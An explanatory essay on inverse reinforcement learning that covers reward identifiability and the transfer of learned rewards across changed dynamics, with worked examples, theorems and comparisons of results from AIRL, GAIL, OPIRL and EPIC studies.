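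The set of all rewards that explain the demonstrations is the *feasible set*. Zhao and colleagues restate a formula for it from Ng and Russell. With a discount, it reads:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) − penalty(s, a)

The learner may choose any number V for each state and any nonnegative penalty for each action the demonstrator doesn't take. Actions the demonstrator takes have zero penalty. The true values of V, with penalties of 0.09 and 0.1, give the building's true reward. Setting V to zero and keeping the penalties gives the advantage. Setting both to zero gives a reward of zero everywhere.

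A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes narrows this down, because the frequency of each mistake indicates the size of its penalty. For demonstrators who maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, Cao and colleagues prove that the feasible rewards are exactly

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

where λ is the weight of the bonus, π is the demonstrator's policy and v is still arbitrary. This leaves one unknown number per state. The building has nine state-action pairs outside G, and so nine unknown rewards. Since the probabilities in each room add up to 1, the policy supplies only five independent facts. That leaves four unknowns, one each for S, A, B and C.

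Some methods choose a single reward by implicitly treating v as constant, which Cao and colleagues say amounts to assuming the demonstrator is myopic. In the building, a learner that did this would conclude that the demonstrator likes pushing the left door for its own sake.

### Why one environment is not enough

The failure at the locked door may come from storing rewards by state and action. If the agent kept the shaped reward for each transition, it would receive 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 every time it pushed the door and stayed at S. It would receive −0.09 only once by going right, so it would go right. Shaping of this form doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics.

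The demonstrations, however, contain no information about that transition, because pushing left never leaves anyone at S while the door is open. Skalse and Abate describe the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. These are shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. S′-redistribution can assign any reward to a result with probability zero. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.1 for pushing left and staying at S. It ranks every policy correctly while the door is open. Once the door is locked, pushing left forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, more than the 0.81 for going right.

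So even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's preferences among policies in one building would not be enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cite their earlier proof that, unless the learner restricts the kinds of reward it considers, a reward learned in one environment can't transfer exactly across all small changes to that environment's dynamics.

If the starting point changes and the dynamics stay the same, any reward that reproduces the demonstrator's choices in every room transfers, but so does a policy copied from demonstrations in every room.

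### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to avoid this problem is to consider fewer rewards. The advantage assigns different values to going left and going right at S, whereas the true reward in the building depends only on reaching G. A learner restricted to rewards that depend only on the state could not choose the advantage.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove two theorems about this for demonstrators with an entropy bonus. By the first, a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if:

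- the true reward is state-only;
- the learned reward is also state-only;
- the learned reward gives the same differences in Q between actions as the true one, in every state of the training environment;
- the training dynamics are *decomposable*.

Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. Links also chain, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. The proof starts from the fact that a wrong reward with the right differences must be a shaped version of the true one. The shaped reward is independent of the action only if the potential is the same in all the states the agent can reach next from a given state. If all states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere, so the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant.

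The building is decomposable because the agent can wait. From S it can reach S, A and B, from A it can reach A and G, and these overlaps continue until every room is linked. A knight on a chessboard does not meet this condition. It alternates between black and white squares, so its moves can't reveal whether its owner generally prefers black squares. A learner could add 1 to the reward for every black square and subtract 1/γ from the reward for every white square without changing the knight's best moves. If the knight were then allowed to stay in place, this reward would keep it on a black square.

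Cao and colleagues found that the definition needs correcting because it leaves the role of the agent's choices unclear. For example, if there is only one action and it leads to a random state, all states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. They show that a state-only reward can be identified if and only if all states are linked, when the dynamics are deterministic or when each state offers as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states.

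The requirement to match differences in Q matters just as much. Suppose the learned reward is state-only and gives 1 for reaching G and 0.09 for every step that ends in A. A demonstrator who never makes mistakes would follow the usual route under this reward, going left at S, because 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.99 beats 0.81, and then from A to G, because 1 beats 0.99. If the door between A and G is then locked, staying in A forever is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0.81, so the agent gets stuck in A. The theorem rules out this reward because left beats right by 0.18 at S instead of the required 0.09. Only a demonstrator who sometimes goes right provides evidence of that difference.

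The second theorem of Fu and colleagues is a converse, stating that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. Their proof uses an agent that moves from a middle state to one of two others and back. One side gives a reward of +1 and the other −1. An equivalent reward attaches the +1 and −1 to the actions that lead to each side. If the actions' destinations are then swapped, an agent that learned the action-based reward keeps going to the bad side. As stated, the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, where it fails because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. It does hold for rewards on states and actions. Under dynamics where all actions in a state lead to the same place, a demonstrator who cares only about states has no reason to prefer any of them, so a disentangled reward must give them all the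 same value.

Both theorems assume a state-only reward, but true rewards often depend on actions too. People care about effort, discomfort and politeness, for example. Suppose the left door has a stiff handle, and pushing it reduces the demonstrator's reward by 0.2. Going left is then worth 0.7, so the demonstrator goes right. A learner restricted to state-only rewards could explain this by subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each step that ends in A. Suppose a renovation then swaps the rooms behind the two doors but leaves the stiff handle on the left door. The demonstrator would go right to reach A and earn 0.9. The learner still avoids A, so it pushes the stiff handle to reach B and earns 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, a regret of 0.29.

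With enough data, the learner can sometimes detect that its assumption is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some set of state values v satisfies

λ × [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ × [average v after a − average v after b]

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. In the building, a demonstrator who makes occasional mistakes provides five independent comparisons: two at S and one each in A, B and C. The five rooms have only four independent differences in value, so the comparisons can conflict. Behavior in A, B and C would imply that A is better than B, while the demonstrator's reluctance to go left at S would imply the opposite. In such a case, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that come closest to satisfying the equations, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

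### Demonstrations in a second environment

To allow for action-dependent rewards, a learner needs another source of information. For example, if the demonstrator also acts with the left door locked and goes right, the learner can rule out the advantage reward, because a demonstrator maximizing it would push the locked door forever.

Other wrong rewards also fit the demonstrations. One gives 0.9 for going on from B, nothing for going on from C, and −0.1 for waiting in C, and otherwise matches the true reward. This is the true reward shaped with a potential of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. It explains the demonstrator's behavior in both versions of the building, including the frequency of every mistake. But if someone unlocks the left door and locks the one between B and C, this reward gives 0.9 for each push on the locked door. The agent goes right and pushes it forever, with a regret of 0.9.

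Locking the left door changes the result of a single action. The new demonstrations force the potential to be equal at S and A but don't constrain it at B or C. A slippery floor would help much more. If every move failed one time in ten and left the agent where it was, matching the demonstrator on both the dry and the slippery floor would force the potential to be the same in every room, which would rule out harmful shaping.

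Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two demonstrators with an entropy bonus share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics, their policies identify the reward up to a constant. The dynamics differ enough when no pair of potentials, one for each environment, changes the reward in the same way in both, unless at least one potential is constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run on the two sets of transition probabilities. With |S| states, the two potentials contain 2|S| unknown numbers, and each state-action pair supplies one equation. The reward is identifiable if and only if the rank of this system, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1. The rank is one short of 2|S| because no behavior can reveal the constant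 in these problems.

Two environments usually pass the test if their dynamics differ throughout. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and five actions, and the environments passed in all 100 tries. So did two versions of a 100-square grid in which moves went astray with probability 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. The two versions of the building with the locked door fail because they are nearly identical.

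The demonstrators can also share one environment if they differ in patience. If a hurried person and a patient one had the same reward but different discounts, a learner could identify the reward from their behavior in the building without any change to the doors. This requires the same condition as identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. A single demonstrator may also face an environment that changes over time, as investors do. In all these cases, the learner has to assume that the reward stayed the same.

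Cao and colleagues also contrast their result with work by Amin and Singh, who did not use an entropy bonus. Amin and Singh showed that, for state-only rewards, watching a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments identifies the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

Sometimes behavior does not fully reveal the reward, no matter how many environments we observe it in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems where part of the state, such as the weather or a market shock, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A demonstrator may love sunshine, but no action can change the weather, so the preference never affects behavior.

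This does no harm as long as the agent can't control the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask only whether every reward that fits the known environments leads to the best policy in a particular new one. They prove that this holds exactly when observing a demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow down the reward further. A similar rank test can check this condition.

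In one experiment, an agent moved on a grid where wind pushed it around, and each demonstrator faced a different pattern of winds. After four demonstrators, further ones added no information. The learned reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy under winds that nobody had demonstrated. In a model of a company's investment decisions, demonstrations at two levels of economic uncertainty, 0.02 and 0.04, were enough to predict the company's behavior at a level of 0.6. With the added assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the learner could identify the reward exactly.

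### How different the environments must be

These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, a pair of environments can pass the rank test and the learner can still recover a useless reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, where the demonstrators want to be in state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 has a slight effect. The pair passes the rank test however slight the effect is. But the demonstrators can hardly influence their state, so their behavior is also nearly optimal for the opposite reward, which penalizes state 1. A learner that recovers this opposite reward will steer away from state 1 in an environment where it can control its state.

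Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use *principal angles* to measure how different two environments are. Each reward is a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. In one environment, the true reward and all its shaped versions form a flat surface with one dimension per state. The learner can infer from demonstrations in that environment which surface the reward is on, but not where on the surface. Two environments give two surfaces, and the true reward lies where they meet.

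Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to surfaces of any dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other. It is always 0 here because both surfaces contain the direction that adds a constant to every reward. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that shared one. If θ₂ is 0, some wrong reward fits both environments perfectly, as happens with the left door open and locked. If θ₂ is close to 0, the surfaces are almost parallel, so a small error in estimating either one moves their meeting point a long way.

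The transfer bound is

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

Here ε̂ is the most that either demonstrator falls short of optimal under the learned reward, ε is the largest regret from re-optimizing that reward under any dynamics, and η and σ are positive constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ₂ roughly quadruples the bound.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid where the wind blew north for one demonstrator and east for the other, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger wind increased θ₂, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the effects of the actions rearranged.

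The bound is too loose for a practitioner to use in deciding how much data to collect. With the standard entropy bonus, it includes the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH / τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H is 1 / (1 − γ), R is the largest possible reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. For three actions, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and τ = 1, the product of these two factors alone exceeds 200 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst-case guarantee and that the constants may be improvable. The exponential factor also grows as τ shrinks, so the guarantee gets weaker as the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes.

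They prove a second bound for a learner with demonstrations from only one environment. The bound depends on the largest principal angle between that environment and the new one, which is small if all the transition probabilities are close. Making a robot arm slightly heavier might keep them all close, but locking a door doesn't, because it completely changes the result of one action.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

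If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, a learner could choose where the expert should demonstrate. Villin and colleagues' learner chooses from a fixed list of dynamics. In each round, it picks one, watches the expert act under it, and updates its estimate of the reward.

The choice depends on how strongly the expert's behavior would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. If changing some part would not affect behavior under particular dynamics, no number of demonstrations there can reveal it. The method has two phases:

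1. *Warm-up.* The learner goes through the available dynamics in turn until its estimate is good enough to guide its choices.
2. *Active selection.* The learner picks the dynamics that would add the most information about the parts of the reward it knows least about.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst regret across the available dynamics shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds. Halving the regret takes about twice as many rounds, compared with about four times as many under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for demonstrations from fixed environments. The rate doesn't depend on the number of available dynamics, though the length of the warm-up does. For other dynamics, the guarantee has an extra term for the parts of the reward that can't be learned under any of the available dynamics, and more demonstrations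 don't reduce it.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how sharply the expert favors better actions. The learner also has to solve a planning problem under each set of dynamics, so it needs accurate models of them.

To compare the method with others, Villin and colleagues generated random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, but some learned from ten different dynamics and others from only one. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 dynamics that none of the learners had seen. Every pair of training dynamics was about equally different in the "evenly diverse" sets, while the "unevenly diverse" sets mixed similar and dissimilar dynamics.

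| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active IRL with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning, one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Robust imitation, several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

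With demonstrations from only one environment, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did worse than cloning the policy on both the evenly and unevenly diverse sets. This fits the theory, since re-optimizing a badly identified reward can be worse than repeating what the demonstrator did. With demonstrations from several environments, IRL did much better than cloning on the evenly diverse sets. On the unevenly diverse sets, IRL was barely ahead when it went through the dynamics in turn, and clearly ahead only when the learner chose among them.

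The comparison with copying from varied data is less conclusive. Robust imitation, which trains one policy on demonstrations from several dynamics, came fairly close to IRL on the evenly diverse sets but did worse than simple cloning on the others. None of the imitation methods adapted to the test dynamics, while the IRL methods planned a new policy for each one. Villin and colleagues didn't test a policy that takes a description of the dynamics as an input, which advocates of copying from varied data would want to see. When all the training dynamics revealed the same information about the reward, imitation was competitive with IRL on those dynamics.

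In a second test, the expert navigated mazes with three goals of different value, and the learner could choose among 100 random layouts. Active selection without a warm-up reached the same regret after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. Villin and colleagues report this fivefold saving, but their guarantee doesn't cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. All the tests used problems small enough to solve exactly and a simulated expert that fit the assumed model.

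The active learner often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, so the learner can infer that no other square is worth more than the rest. Locking both doors to G in the building would provide a similar test. A demonstrator who valued each step in A at 0.09 would tend to stay there, while one who cared only about G would have no reason to.

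## Head-to-head tests when the dynamics change

The mazes used to test active IRL were small enough for the learner to solve exactly. A simulated robot with continuous joint angles is too complex for that, so the learner has to approximate both the reward and the policy with neural networks. Several teams have compared inferred rewards with copied policies on two tasks of this kind, which Fu and colleagues designed to test an algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

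### How AIRL works

AIRL builds on GAIL. Once a GAIL learner matches the demonstrator, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so it contains no reward that anyone could re-optimize elsewhere. AIRL avoids this by fixing the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

Here π is the learner's current policy, so the only unknown is the function f. Training repeats four steps:

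1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust f so that D is high for the demonstrator's transitions and low for the learner's.
3. Give the learner a reward of log D − log(1 − D) for each transition, which simplifies to f − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy for that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the building with two doors, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 goes left at S 55% of the time and takes each of the other two actions about 22% of the time. Suppose f already equals the logarithm of these probabilities, but the learner still chooses among the three actions uniformly at random. Going left then earns log(0.55 / 0.33) ≈ 0.5, and each of the other actions earns log(0.22 / 0.33) ≈ −0.4, so the learner starts going left more often. When its probabilities match the demonstrator's, every action earns 0 and D is 0.5 everywhere, but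 f is still 0.9 higher for left than for right, which reflects the demonstrator's preference.

This f is the advantage function, which would make the agent push a locked door forever. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second function h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Since g depends only on the state, it can't favor left over right at S. The preference must come from h, which must be 1 higher for A than for B, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After training, the learner discards h and keeps g. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. The proof also requires all states to be linked.

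Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. AIRL recovered that reward when its reward term g could depend only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the reward. They then changed the transition probabilities and re-optimized a policy for each recovered reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, but the policy for the shaped one did little better than acting at random.

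### The maze and the ant

In the maze test, a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. The way around is on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterward. In the other test, the demonstrations show the four-legged Ant running forward, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. According to Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the disabled joints produce 1/150 of the torque that the other joints produce for the same action.

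For AIRL, Fu and colleagues kept the learned reward and trained a new policy for it in the changed environment. For GAIL, which has no reward to keep, they ran the learned policy unchanged. They also tested GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial IRL method that scores whole runs instead of single transitions.

In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The GAIL policy took its old path, now blocked, and scored −29.9, while GAN-GCL scored about −40. On the ant, average scores over five runs were 130.3 for the state-only AIRL reward, −58.8 for the GAIL policy and about −44 for GAN-GCL. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The ant trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant runs sideways. The GAIL ant didn't move forward at all, even though GAIL had been nearly optimal on the intact body.

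GAN-GCL was a weak baseline, since it also failed to learn most tasks in their original environments. The comparison with GAIL is more informative, because GAIL and AIRL did about equally well when the dynamics stayed the same.

Making AIRL's reward depend only on the state helps it transfer, but can reduce performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and only 892 when it couldn't, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. A user would therefore have to choose the reward's form based on whether the environment is likely to change. Arnob tried to avoid this choice by using one form for both purposes. In his version, which reuses old experience, a state-only reward gave the best imitation.

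### Replications that disagree

Later teams repeated the ant test with AIRL and with their own methods. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a state-only reward can't include a penalty for using too much torque, which matters in most walking tasks. They found that ants trained on such a reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

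Their method lets the reward depend on actions and uses *empowerment* as the shaping term. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects where it ends up. In the building, where every move has one certain result, it is the logarithm of the number of places the agent can reach in one step, which is log 3 ≈ 1.1 at S and log 2 ≈ 0.7 in A. The method also encourages the learner to seek states with high empowerment, so that it doesn't copy the demonstrations too narrowly. This may help in practice, but behavior in one environment still can't identify a reward that depends on actions.

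*OPIRL* (2021) kept AIRL's discriminator but trained it on stored experience, which reduces the practice needed. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues compared this method with AIRL and with f-IRL, a 2020 method that fits a reward by matching the states the demonstrator visited. They also ran policies copied by two imitation methods, DAC and OPOLO, unchanged. The table shows the average scores on the ant with damaged front legs. A dash means they didn't report the comparison.

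| What the ant used after the change | Fu and colleagues | Qureshi and colleagues | Hoshino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, unchanged | −58.8 (GAIL) | – | −39.4 (DAC), −47.2 (OPOLO) |
| Reward from AIRL | 130.3 | 175.5 | −9.1 |
| Reward from Qureshi's method | – | 348.4 | – |
| Reward from f-IRL | – | – | 463.1 |
| Reward from OPIRL | – | – | 621.9 |
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 | 729.9 |

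The true reward produced different scores in the three studies, so the raw numbers aren't comparable across columns. Dividing each score by the true reward's score corrects for this only roughly, because a score of 0 has no special meaning on this scale. AIRL reaches 41% of the true reward's score in each of the first two studies and about 0% in the third. Qureshi's method reaches 81%, f-IRL 63% and OPIRL 85%.

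The maze results conflict in the same way. Qureshi and colleagues report a score of −8.1 for AIRL, close to the −5.0 of a policy trained on the true reward. Hoshino and colleagues report −44.4 for AIRL and −8.4 for the true reward. Their unchanged DAC policy scored −32.1, better than policies re-optimized on the rewards from AIRL or f-IRL (−120.0). Only OPIRL, at −14.4, did better than the copied policies.

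AIRL's failure in the third study probably began before the transfer. In the same study's tests on the intact ant, AIRL never scored above 57 in a million steps of practice, while the demonstrator averaged 4,875. A learner that can't do the original task is unlikely to have learned a useful reward from it.

OPIRL also did poorly when Hoshino and colleagues doubled the length of all the ant's legs. It averaged 2,024, with a standard deviation of 1,435 across runs, compared with 5,419 for the true reward. The copied policies scored below 0.

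### Whether the training algorithm decides the result

Two papers from 2024 attribute many of AIRL's failures to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from runs of the current policy. They include TRPO, which Fu and colleagues used, and PPO (proximal policy optimization). *Off-policy* algorithms, such as SAC (soft actor-critic), also reuse older runs, so they usually need far fewer new ones. SAC also adds an entropy bonus.

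Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried PPO and SAC both for learning the reward in the original environment and for training a policy on it in the new one. They ran five tests, three with changes to a maze and two with changes to the ant, which had either its front legs disabled or its legs doubled. Rewards learned with PPO and then optimized with SAC performed nearly as well as the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm optimized them. Using PPO at both stages was competitive only in the simplest maze.

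This design supports the claim that the algorithm used to learn the reward matters, because it changes that algorithm while holding the second one fixed. It is less clear why it matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that if AIRL with SAC reproduces the demonstrator's choices, the learned reward is

r′(s) = r(s) + γ × (average f of the next state) − f(s) + γα × (average of log π at the next step)

where r is the true reward, f is any function of the state, α is the weight of the entropy bonus and π is the demonstrator's policy. The last term depends on how the demonstrator acted under the old dynamics, so it can mislead an agent under new ones. With PPO, the term is absent.

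The theorem assumes that the demonstrator maximizes reward without an entropy bonus while the learner has one. Fu and colleagues assume that both have the bonus, so the same term appears in the demonstrator's values and the learner's and cancels, and SAC should cause no problem. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between demonstrator and learner more than a defect of SAC. Switching to PPO doesn't fully remove the mismatch, because AIRL's training reward, f − log π(a | s), already includes an entropy bonus.

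The second paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), gives a different reason for the same pattern. An off-policy learner can correct for old data by weighting each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy went left half the time and the current one goes left 90% of the time, the weights are 1.8 for left and 0.2 for right. They average 1 over the old data, but their variance is 0.64, while an on-policy learner's weights are always 1. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that this extra noise spoils the learned reward. However, the SAC update that Arnob gives for his off-policy AIRL contains no such ratio, so the calculation doesn't directly apply to that algorithm.

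Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also argue that AIRL's theory is sound in large environments, so the fault must lie with the training algorithm. They replace the condition that all states are linked with a new one:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They use random matrix theory to show that a large matrix of random transition probabilities almost always satisfies this condition, even with a few obstacles.

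But the condition doesn't guarantee transfer. The knight that alternates between black and white squares satisfies it, as long as it makes every legal move some of the time, because it can then reach any square from any other. We still can't tell from its moves whether its owner prefers black squares. The proof averages over the demonstrator's actions, which discards the comparisons between actions that identify a reward. Random transition probabilities are also a poor model of a maze, where an agent can move only to neighboring positions.

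The experiments therefore support the diagnosis better than the theory does. However, the two 2024 papers share authors and report the same five tests with the same pattern of results, so they are not independent evidence. OPIRL is a partial counterexample, since it learned its reward off-policy and still reached 85% of the score obtained with the true reward on the damaged ant. Both papers report that OPIRL did worse than their combination of PPO and SAC.

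Using PPO also makes the practice take longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues considered the reward learned after 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million on the ant. At 20 steps per second, 9 million steps would take a real robot 125 hours of continuous movement, not including the time to retrain it after its body was changed.

### Is the comparison fair?

These tests train a new policy on the learned reward in the changed environment, but run the copied policy there without further training. Hoshino and colleagues explain that imitation methods recover no reward, so they transferred the trained policy instead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did the same with behavioral cloning. A score of −58.8 for the copied policy against 130.3 for the learned reward therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reward and how much from the extra training.

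Practice alone doesn't fully explain the results. Qureshi and colleagues allowed the same practice with an AIRL reward that could depend on actions, but it scored only 46.1 on the damaged ant, compared with 175.5 for the state-only version. GAN-GCL's rewards scored about −44, also with practice. These comparisons are fairer, and they show that practice with a bad reward can be ineffective. They are more direct evidence for the theory about which rewards transfer than for the advantage of inferring rewards over copying policies.

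A fairer test of rewards against policies would include several other baselines:

- A copied policy that keeps training in the new environment for as many steps as the reward gets. It needs something to train on, such as a score for reaching the demonstrator's states. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a learner with such a score did far better than an unadapted clone on an ant with shortened front legs.
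- A policy copied from demonstrations with the wall in many positions, with the wall's position as an input.
- A version of each method with an accurate model of the new environment, so that planning replaces practice.
- Scores for every method after different amounts of practice, starting from none. With no practice, an AIRL agent has only the policy it learned in the old environment, so it is no better prepared than a copied policy.

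The 2026 comparison by Villin and colleagues included only part of this list. It tested a policy trained to copy demonstrations from several dynamics, but the policy did not receive the dynamics as an input.

The tasks also favor IRL because the demonstrators were policies trained on a known reward, which in the maze depended mostly on reaching a particular place. Human demonstrators are less consistent and may care about things the learner's reward can't represent.

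### Route choice

Choosing a route through a road network is a practical case where the comparison could be more equal. With a map of the new roads, a planner can find the best route for any reward without practicing on them. A copied policy can also use the map if its inputs describe the roads ahead.

Google researchers reported in 2023 that an IRL system trained on people's trips improved route quality in Google Maps worldwide by 16% to 24%, measured by how often the suggested route exactly matched the one a traveler took. Because the result is worldwide and the baseline was Google's existing routing system, it isn't a test of transfer to an unfamiliar city. A direct test would train IRL and policy copying on trips from some cities, give both the map of a new city, and compare their routes with the ones local people choose. Even then, a difference could arise because people in the new city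 weigh time, tolls and safety differently.

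## What happens when an inferred reward is optimized somewhere new

In some of the maze and ant tests, training a new policy on an inferred reward worked worse than running the copied policy unchanged. The main objection to IRL would explain this. An agent that re-optimizes a reward picks the highest-scoring option out of everything it could do in the new environment, and an option can score highest because it is good or because the inferred reward overrates it.

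### One wrong score in a hundred

Suppose an agent can settle in any one of 100 rooms. One room is worth 1, another 98 are worth 0.5 each, and the last is worth 0. The learned reward is right about 99 rooms but assigns 1.2 to the worthless one, so its average error is only 1.2 / 100 = 0.012. The agent goes to the room with the highest learned reward, which is the worthless one, and has a regret of 1, the largest possible. A reward that scored every room 0.2 too high would have an average error about 17 times as large but a regret of 0.

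The average error is even lower when the learner calculates it over its training data. If demonstrators enter the worthless room once in 10,000 visits, the average error is 0.00012. If the room is locked during the demonstrations, the error doesn't show up in the data at all, and it does no harm until someone unlocks the door.

Ordinary noise has a similar effect. Suppose all 100 rooms are equally good and each learned score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 0.25 too high. With 10,000 rooms it will be about 0.39 too high, so the highest score becomes less reliable as the agent gets more options.

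A cloned policy can also be wrong about one room in 100. The mistake hurts performance if the clone ends up in that room, but the clone doesn't search for the room.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compare a learned reward with the true one without training a policy. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), takes two steps. It first removes any reward shaping by adjusting the reward of each transition:

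C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has raised or lowered the reward for a transition, it has also changed these averages by an amount that cancels it. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

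The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret under any dynamics, on one condition:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large enough that, at every time step, the best policies for the two rewards make each transition at most K times as often as it appears in the test data. If the test data include the worthless room once in 10,000 transitions and the optimized agent stays there permanently, K is at least 10,000. With γ = 0.9, the distance is then multiplied by at least 1.6 million. If the test data never include the room, no K is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

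A small error on the training data therefore doesn't limit regret by itself. The data must also cover the places where the optimized policy will go, and nobody knows where those are until the reward has been optimized. Spreading the test data evenly over all conceivable transitions avoids the problem, but only in small environments. For the building with two doors, which has five rooms and at most three actions, K could then be as high as 5 × 5 × 3 = 75.

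Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in the maze where the wall moves after training. They compared four learned rewards with Mirage, a reward they had designed to make the distance misleading. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. It is a maze version of the hundred-room example. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one, measured on two sets of transitions, and the average true return of new policies trained on it.

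| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, random and expert movement | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons of runs | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
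| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Measured on random movement, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, yet the policies trained on it were among the worst. Measured on the expert's movement alone, its distance was 0.00005, the same as the true reward's. An IRL learner usually gets only expert movement. The error showed up in the mixed data because the expert often went around the wall and random actions then took it off course, close to the false goal.

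Later work criticizes the first step of the calculation and the regret bound. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), the random draws in the first step evaluate learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that DARD, a successor to EPIC, uses a model of the dynamics to concentrate on physically possible transitions. *STARC* (2023) argues that the kind of regret EPIC bounds isn't usually the relevant one in practice, and proves that EPIC gives no such bound for a more informative kind.

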